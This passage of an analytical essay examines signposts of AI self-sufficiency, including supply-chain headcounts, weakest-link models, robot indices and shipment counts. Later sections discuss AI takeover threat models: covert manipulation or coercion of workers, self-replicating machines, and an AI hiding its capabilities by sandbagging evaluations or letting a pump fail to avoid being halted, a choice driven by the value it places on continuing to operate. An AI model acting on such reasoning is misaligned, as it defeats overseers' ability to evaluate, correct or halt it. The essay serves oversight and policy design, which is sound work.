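These counts assume that the people who remain have the right skills. If 99% of humanity died at random, about 80 million people would be left, which is probably more than the AI supply chain needs. But any particular group of 100 specialists would have a 37% chance of having no survivors.

### When AI supplies the expertise

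Some jobs in the headcount require rare skills, while others are jobs that almost anyone could do with good instructions. Better AI could move jobs from the first group to the second.

Before robots take over most physical work, Forethought expects a stage in which AI directs human workers, much like the arrangement with cameras and earpieces that Cotra described to Lee. An AI system could advise each worker and also use data from the workers' sensors to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This could in principle spread quite quickly because it requires better AI but not better robots. Many more people would do physical work, since AI would do most of today's desk work.

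Forethought roughly guesses that physical output would rise about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and people switching to manual work would double the manual workforce. Only the first two changes would reduce the number of people needed for a given output, together by a factor of about six. If the AI supply chain needs 30 million people now, it could then produce the same amount with about 5 million, without any new robots. The gain might be smaller in chipmaking, where the leading companies are already very well run.

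People's leverage could fall much further than the number of people needed. Suppose a job takes 5,000 people and only 6,000 know how to do it. Then an AI system becomes able to guide any healthy adult through the job after a month's practice. The job still takes 5,000 people, but employers can now choose from hundreds of millions. Expertise would no longer give workers leverage, even though AI still needed their physical labor, and they could win concessions only if an enormous number of people refused to do the job.

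Many people already take detailed instructions at work because they need the wages. Lee hopes people wouldn't accept such instructions from an AI system, and some probably wouldn't.

AI agents have begun to hire people for physical jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna, an AI agent running a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. At a café run the same way, the lead agent advertised a barista job, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. RentAHuman, an online marketplace, lets AI agents hire people to make deliveries or take photographs, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. These examples show that AI can find willing workers, but not that it can make up for skills they lack, since most people could do these jobs without an AI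 system's help.

Some evidence suggests that AI advice doesn't easily replace manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with the leading AI models of the time and others with only the internet. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Current models are much better, and one that watched through a camera might catch mistakes that a novice wouldn't think to mention in a chat. But some of the difficulty was in doing the manual work itself, where advice helps less.

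A useful headcount would give both the number of people the supply chain needs and the number whom an AI-guided newcomer couldn't replace within, say, a month. It could also record who has to be on site, because an employer can look for remote staff anywhere in the world. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) separates direct physical help from remote help. Yamakawa also suggests that people might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep their leverage, though this could make relations with AI more hostile.

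### Combining the four indicators

A headcount for the whole supply chain doesn't show where a walkout would do the most damage. The four indicators can help show this, but averaging them would be a mistake. Suppose data centers, fabs and power plants would each keep 99% of their output without people, and the grid would keep none. The average would be about 74%, even though the whole chain would stop without electricity.

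The weakest link therefore limits what the whole chain can produce. Economists often call models with this property O-ring models, after the faulty seal that led to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the formal version to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer.

The indicators can't simply go into a formula that picks the lowest score, because they measure different things. Somebody first has to estimate how long each link would run alone, and how long AI systems could manage after it stopped. Here are invented figures for a walkout across the whole chain:

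| Link | Run-on time | Stocks or backup | AI output falls after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs | 3 days | 180 days of spare chips | 183 days |
| Power plants | 30 days | 2 days of generator fuel | 32 days |
| Grid | 60 days | 2 days of generator fuel | 62 days |
| Data centers | 90 days | None | 90 days |

The fabs stop first but affect AI last, because of the spare chips. The power plants set the limit at 32 days. Robots that kept the fabs running for a month, or the data centers for a year, would not change that limit. If the power plants could run without people for 90 days, the grid would set the limit instead, at 62 days.

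The table omits robots produced per worker because that affects replacement time instead. If the owners took 100 days to replace everyone after the walkout, they would lose 68 days of output with the original power plants and 38 days with the improved ones.

Not every input is a link in this sense. Steel companies buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and entertaining clients, so a model that treats every input as essential predicts that closing restaurants will cripple steel production. To avoid this problem when modelling the UK's first Covid lockdown, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (*In and out of lockdown*, 2021) had industry analysts rate whether each of 55 industries could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. In their model, an industry's daily output is the smallest of three amounts: what its available workers can make, what its stocks of critical inputs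 allow, and what customers order.

In May 2020 they forecast that UK output would be 21.5% lower in the second quarter than at the end of 2019, and the actual fall was 22.1%. When they assumed that every input was essential and applied severe shocks, the model economy collapsed almost completely. Deciding which inputs were essential took judgment. The first version of the model, in *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), ignored inputs that analysts rated between critical and unimportant, while the later version treated them as half-critical.

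A similar survey could find the critical links for AI, but it would need to cover longer periods. A fab could run for two months without the universities that train its engineers, but not for 20 years. The survey would also need to cover imports, which Pichler and colleagues assumed never ran short. That assumption would make little sense for a supply chain that depends on Taiwanese chips and Dutch lithography machines.

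### The National Autonomous Work Index

Another approach is to count the work that robots do. A proposed National Autonomous Work Index would add up, across all types of robot in a country,

number of robots × hours each works in a year × task factor.

The task factor, which ranges from 0.5 to slightly above 1, reflects how fully that type of robot can substitute for a person. A million robots that each work 6,000 hours a year, with a task factor of 0.8, provide the equivalent of 4.8 billion hours of human work, about as much as 2.5 million full-time workers. A government could publish the index alongside its employment statistics and use it to plan for displaced workers and for the electricity that robots will need.

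The index could help estimate replacement time, because a country with many versatile robots might be able to move some of them into jobs that people had abandoned. But it would not show which people remain indispensable. If another million robots started packing parcels, the index would double and the AI supply chain would still need the same people. If 200 robots learned to repair a chipmaking tool that only a hundred engineers can repair now, those engineers could lose all their leverage, even though the robots would add at most 1.2 million hours, or 0.025% of the original total.

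The formula also has no term for the people who steer or repair the robots, and the task factor is hard to estimate. Raising that factor from 0.5 to 1 doubles the index even if the robots do the same work. A better measure of leverage would list robot hours by task, alongside the hours people still work and how long production could continue without them.

### Making a first estimate

Spending can give a crude estimate of the headcount. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on building and running AI infrastructure. Nearly all of this eventually becomes wages, profits or taxes somewhere in the supply chain. With one worker for every $50,000 spent, the chain employs 20 million people. If chipmakers' large profits raise that figure to $200,000, it employs 5 million. Cotra's guess of tens of millions is therefore plausible, though perhaps a little high.

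Input-output tables would allow a separate estimate for each industry that includes workers at its suppliers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* finds that losing $1 million of demand directly eliminates about two jobs in durable-goods factories and ten in retail, but the factories' losses spread much further through other industries.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* shows how many jobs across the US economy are supported by $1 million of production in each industry. The bureau withdrew it in February 2026 because of an error in the underlying data, and planned to publish a new version with its next employment projections.

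AI's supply chain crosses many borders, so a better starting point would be the OECD's *Trade in employment* database, which estimates how many jobs in each country depend on demand from abroad. *Measuring employment in global value chains by workforce characteristics*, also from the OECD, describes an extension that divides these jobs by occupation and education for 43 countries. That would give a rough first split between skilled workers and those an AI system could direct.

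*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that some other methods produce smaller job figures, partly because they adjust for workers whom data centers draw from other jobs. That adjustment helps a mayor judge whether a data center will reduce unemployment, but it would be wrong for measuring leverage, because an electrician who left another job to work on a data center can still walk off the site.

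The largest error would probably come from infrastructure that AI shares with everyone else. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said it was hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. About 22.6 million people worked in electricity generation, grids and storage in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. If AI used 1% of the world's electricity, an input-output table would assign it roughly 1% of these workers, or 226,000. That could undercount the workers AI needs, because a power line needs a repair crew even if AI uses only 1% of its electricity.

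Counting all 22.6 million would overstate the number, because AI could do without the power lines to most homes. The right number is somewhere in between, and no employment table contains it. That uncertainty is much larger than the entire chip workforce, which SEMI Foundation expects will need to reach 2.6 million by 2030. Researchers could narrow the range by asking utilities which plants, lines and crews they would keep if they had to supply only data centers, fabs and their suppliers.

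The broad categories in input-output tables also hide small groups of specialists, such as a hundred engineers who repair an essential chipmaking tool. To find them, researchers would have to interview fab managers, read service contracts and study court rulings on minimum staffing during strikes. They could publish a yearly list of the groups that employers couldn't replace before production stopped, even before settling whether the total headcount is 5 million or 50 million.

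## Ways the signposts could mislead

A yearly list of irreplaceable workers could be out of date within weeks if robots suddenly learned to do their jobs. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies, in which case a single software advance could be enough.

### A jump in software

A person with a headset and hand controls can steer some robots through chores that the same robots would botch alone. Researchers could measure this gap by having a robot attempt 50 maintenance jobs twice, first with a trained operator steering it and then by itself. If it finishes 40 with the operator and 10 alone, better software could add about 30 jobs without new hardware. If it finishes 10 both times, its hardware is probably the limit.

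Cotra's timetable suggests that the warning would come late. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI systems to become just able to do AI research without people within a couple of years. She thinks they might contribute more to it than people do a couple of years after that, and do it better without people within another year. She expects systems that learn physical skills from very little data only at the end of this process. The four indicators might therefore rise slowly for years and then all rise quickly together. She also told Lee that self-sufficiency is a pretty late milestone, and that weaker ones will probably matter more for policy.

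However, the number of robots limits how much work new software could take over. Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and shipped about 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, so perhaps 60,000 exist. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026), a review of what robots can do without human control, found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times slower than people but can make up for some of this by working 20 hours a day. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours every day would do 35 hours of human work a week. All 60,000 could then replace about 52,000 full-time workers, or 210,000 if the new software also brought them up to human speed.

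That might be enough to break a technicians' strike, but it is less than 1% of the 30 million people the AI supply chain may need. If the fleet doubled every year, the same advance four years later would replace 16 times as many people. Production figures therefore give a rough upper limit on how much a software advance could change in its first few months, but that limit would rise as useful robots attracted far more investment in robot factories.

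Capability tests might indicate roughly when the jump will come. Epoch AI sorts tasks into five stages, from early research to production deployment, and considers the main obstacle to be transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects and places it hasn't trained on. In one demonstration, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence unlocked a door and a lockbox. It turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. A robot that could repair a pump of a kind it had never seen would be much stronger evidence that existing machines were about to become useful.

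The tests and the production figures are more informative together. If transfer improved quickly while 5 million physically capable robots were in shops and theme parks, governments would have reason to worry even if robots still did almost no data-center repairs. But the robots' bodies have to suit the work. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Amazon runs a new robot model on 500 machines. Amazon has more than a million robots, but the ones that only carry shelves have no hands, so new software wouldn't enable them to do repairs.

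Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI counts only work that machines already do, which could make warnings come even later. Cotra calls this "a feature rather than a bug", because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can. She thinks AI companies could move into any part of the supply chain that lagged behind, and that newer AI systems would be put to work quickly because earlier ones would already have automated much of the chain. Anyone who expects a long delay between capability and deployment disagrees with her about something important, and a definition based on deployment makes that disagreement explicit. It is also easier to check who repairs a power plant than to determine what an AI system could do if allowed to.

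This defence implies that the signposts would give the least warning when people most need it. If Cotra is right that deployment will trail capability by a couple of years at most, figures on deployed work can give only about that much notice, whereas they could give decades if Lee is right. The risk of such short notice is a good reason to act on capability tests and production trends before the deployment figures move much.

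### Taking control without replacing people

Cotra acknowledges that an AI system might take over the world while people still do its physical work. It might also manipulate or coerce people, perhaps in secret, into building what it needs to become self-sufficient.

The four indicators would not reveal a takeover of this kind. Technicians would still replace cables, robot factories would employ as many people per robot as before, fabs would still need a night shift, and crews would still mend power lines. Anyone who read the figures as a measure of safety would be falsely reassured. If the AI system later replaced its workers, the indicators would rise, but by then it might control the companies and agencies that publish them.

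The best reply is that such an AI system would still have a weakness and a reason to get rid of it. Cotra suggests that an AI system attempting a takeover in the near future would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. One sign might be an automation project that makes no commercial sense, such as a company spending $500 million on robots to replace $5 million a year of labor. There could be innocent explanations, including vanity, but it would be worth asking who proposed the project.

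Leverage also requires that people be able to refuse, so governments could record whether refusals still work. They could count how often strikes at fabs and data centers won concessions, workers left without penalty, and operators obeyed shutdown orders in drills. If these numbers fell while AI still depended on people's work, that would suggest people were losing leverage in a way that the four indicators don't measure.

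### Machines too small to count

The other route Cotra takes seriously doesn't need humanoids or automated fabs. In her debate with Lee, she imagined very capable AI systems directing people and robots in lab research that produced small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Her essay describes a possible end point at which AI runs inside bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

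The indicators would probably stay flat while self-replicating machines multiplied. If one gram of these machines doubled every six hours with no shortages, there would be about a million tonnes after ten days, so a yearly survey of fab staffing would be too infrequent to help.

Lee doubts that this will happen soon. He points out that airplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and lands on a branch. He thinks very capable AI would probably find a way eventually, but that it might take a different kind of technology and decades of development. Cotra replies that it is hard to put a very low upper limit on the probability. Robot statistics can't settle their disagreement about how fast systems far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology.

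The research stage might be visible, since it would use laboratories, reagents and skilled staff. A separate signpost could track how many experiments AI systems design and run with little human review, particularly experiments on things that copy themselves. Without such a signpost, flat readings on the four indicators are no reason to worry less about this route.

### Demonstrations, pilots and hiring booms

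The signposts could also suggest that leverage is disappearing when it isn't. For example, shipment counts show how many robots left the factory, but not how they are being used. In August 2026 an industry committee in China announced that the country had shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in six months, and cited the shipments as evidence that the sector had moved past small trials into "routine deployment" (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The next day, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gave the same figure but described robots at work on trial factory lines.

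Even the number of shipments is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three different counts for the same six months, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives another from the research firm IDC:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
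| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese companies |
| The Chinese industry committee | More than 40,000 from China |

Comparing the lowest count for one period with the highest for the next would make humanoid robot shipments appear to double even if nothing had changed. Anyone tracking the trend should stick to one source and check what it counts as a humanoid.

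Epoch AI's stages help identify overstated claims of deployment. A task reaches the pilot stage when robots do it in real workplaces within a limited scope, and the production stage only when they do it commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality. The company Figure claimed 95% accuracy for a humanoid robot that sorted packages for an hour in an unedited video, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Epoch AI classed package sorting as validated in the lab, because it knew of no real deployment. Meta's data-center trials would count as pilots at most.

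Hidden teleoperation is harder to correct for, because the public may not know it is happening. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, written by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics lab, describes a speaker at a technology conference who asked a humanoid robot for a hug. The robot embraced him and the audience applauded, but an operator out of the audience's sight was steering every movement with a headset and a remote control.

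If companies did the same with repairs, robots' share of technician work could look high while an operator made the decisions on every job. To detect this, auditors could check control logs and ask how many people the company employs to operate robots. Cutting the robot's network connection wouldn't be a fair test, because a robot that needs no operator may still rely on an AI model in a distant data center. Although a steered demonstration is poor evidence of what robots can do alone, the hug does show that the robot's body could do the movement, which better software might let it do without an operator.

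Automation can also raise both output and hiring, if companies automate most of a job and then expand, as Lee expects. Robots' share of the work would then rise sharply, even though the company employed more people than before and would lose more if they all left. The false alarm would be obvious if the company published the hours people worked as well as the robots' share.

Employment figures can mislead in the opposite direction too. Suppose an AI company employs 10,000 people to build data centers and 1,000 to run them. Over two years, robots take over all the work of running them, while a construction boom doubles the number of builders. Employment rises from 11,000 to 20,000. A walkout used to threaten the existing data centers within weeks, but now it would only stop the company from adding more. Any count should therefore separate the people who build data centers from those who run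 them.

### Hiding what machines can do

So far the figures have been misleading by accident or because of marketing. A rule that restricted AI at a certain level would give someone a reason to falsify them. Mohseni analyses one such rule, under which people halt any AI that proves highly capable.

In the model, some AI systems are highly capable and the rest are not, and some are misaligned. People see only the result of an evaluation. They would halt an AI that they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell whether it is aligned and the possible harm outweighs the possible benefit. An AI that scores low may continue. A capable AI can therefore show its ability and be certain of a halt, or hide it and perhaps continue. If V is what continuing is worth to the AI and η is the probability that the evaluation catches the deception, hiding pays whenever it costs less than

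(1 − η)V.

Suppose continuing to operate is worth 100 to an AI and evaluations catch half of all deceptions. Hiding its capabilities is then worth 50 on average, so every capable AI hides them if the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 50. Aligned AIs do this too, because they also lose by being halted and may expect to do people good by continuing. Low scores then can't distinguish weak systems from capable ones that escaped detection, and catching an AI hiding its capabilities gives no evidence about whether it is misaligned.

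The result holds only if highly capable AI systems are fairly rare, because otherwise people would stop trusting low scores. If a weak AI is worth 1 to people, a capable one is worth −4 on average, and evaluations catch half of the capable ones that hide their abilities, people should keep accepting low scores only while at most a third of AI systems are highly capable. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems value continuing to operate. But Mohseni cites research in which language models deliberately underperformed on evaluations, so some AI systems can already hide their abilities.

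A rule based on physical dependence would avoid part of this problem, because a company can't hide a fab, thousands of robots or an empty car park as easily as an AI system can answer a test question wrongly. But the company could still hide how little it needs its staff. Suppose a government will close any fab that can run without people, and a fab that makes $5 billion a year in profit no longer needs its 1,000 technicians. Keeping them on at $100,000 each costs $100 million a year. By the same formula, this is profitable unless inspectors have at least a 98% chance of catching the pretence. The pretence would at least keep some people on site who knew how the fab worked.

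An AI system could deliberately underperform in trials in which people leave a site, as it could in other capability evaluations. If a capable system controlled the maintenance robots and knew that a good result would lead to restrictions, it could let a pump fail. Records of who normally does the repairs are harder for an AI system to fake, if people collect them. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AI systems they monitor, which here might mean having a person read the door logs.

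Companies can also decline to answer. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, who wants stricter rules, asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often remote workers help their vehicles. All seven refused to say. Most said that these workers give guidance and don't drive, although Tesla said that its staff can take control at up to 10 miles per hour. The refusals suggest that voluntary requests won't produce the figures the signposts depend on, though they don't prove that the vehicles need help often. A regulator would need the power to demand records and to punish companies that falsified them.

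### Bargaining before the leverage goes

Accurate signposts could also cause trouble by showing people that their bargaining position is about to get worse. Mohseni draws on theories of war to explain why. A party that is growing stronger can't convincingly promise to keep today's terms, since it will be able to break them later. The other party may therefore prefer to act while it still can.

Suppose people now get 50 units of some good and an AI system gets 50. If development continues, the total will grow to 1,000, but the AI will be strong enough to leave people only 20. People who foresee this will halt development and keep their 50. Both sides would do better if the AI could bind itself to giving people 100 and keeping 900. Without a promise they can rely on, it is sensible for people to halt development, even though this wastes 900 units.

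Mohseni computes a larger example in which the AI's capability grows fiftyfold, across a range of possible levels of later independence and bargaining power. If the AI puts no weight on human welfare, halts that leave both sides worse off occur in 65% of the cases. This rises to 86% at a weight of 0.8, because people then have a better deal to protect. The share is still 43% at a weight of 0.99 and falls to zero only above about 0.995. These percentages depend on the chosen range and are not forecasts, but they show that a moderately well-meaning AI could make the problem worse.

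A binding promise would remove the need for such halts, but it has to hold even against a party that may later be clever enough to evade enforcement. The terms people can negotiate also depend on how strong they are at the time. Mohseni concludes that people should build the means of commitment while they can still halt the transition to independent AI. If AI remains a tool, the promises would have to come from the companies and governments that control it. A government might, for example, permit an unstaffed fab only if it has an off switch that the owner can't disable, or if the public gets a share of the profits. The owner has more reason to accept while it still needs permits, grid connections and staff.

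### What a threshold could set off

A threshold is more useful if people decide in advance what will happen when an indicator reaches it. The mildest responses would be to audit the figures or require more of them to be published. A government could go further and require sites to keep trained people and manual controls, test their off switches, or get approval before opening a building that people can't maintain. The most drastic response would be to stop training more capable AI or shut down existing systems.

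During the ambiguous period that Cotra thinks likely, officials could easily keep waiting for better evidence, and companies would lobby for delay at every stage. An automatic trigger adopted beforehand would at least force a decision.

But an automatic halt would rely on measurements that aren't good enough. If a government had set a limit of 30,000 humanoids in half a year, two of the five counts for early 2026 would have triggered it and three would not. Indicators of rare events also produce many false alarms. Suppose people are close to losing their leverage in one year out of 20, and an indicator gives the alarm in 90% of such years and in 10% of the others. Over 20 years, it would give an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. At those odds, an alarm would still justify an audit, but probably not a shutdown that disrupted hospitals and banks. A government might also abandon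 the rule after one false alarm.

Companies and AI systems that know what triggers a response also know what to conceal and when to hurry. A chipmaker that expected a ban on new unstaffed fabs once a threshold was reached might rush to finish three of them first. Secret thresholds would reduce this problem, but nobody could check whether the government had kept to them. A country that halted alone might only move the work abroad, so a halt may require an international agreement, which would need public thresholds.

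It therefore seems best to make the cheap, reversible steps automatic and let people decide whether to order a halt. For instance, if robots' share of cooling repairs passed some level, an inspection could follow within 30 days without a vote. If several indicators moved together and results on capability tests also improved, a rule could require a government to decide publicly, within a fixed time, whether to restrict further automation. Officials could still decide wrongly, but they couldn't put off the decision by asking for another year of data.
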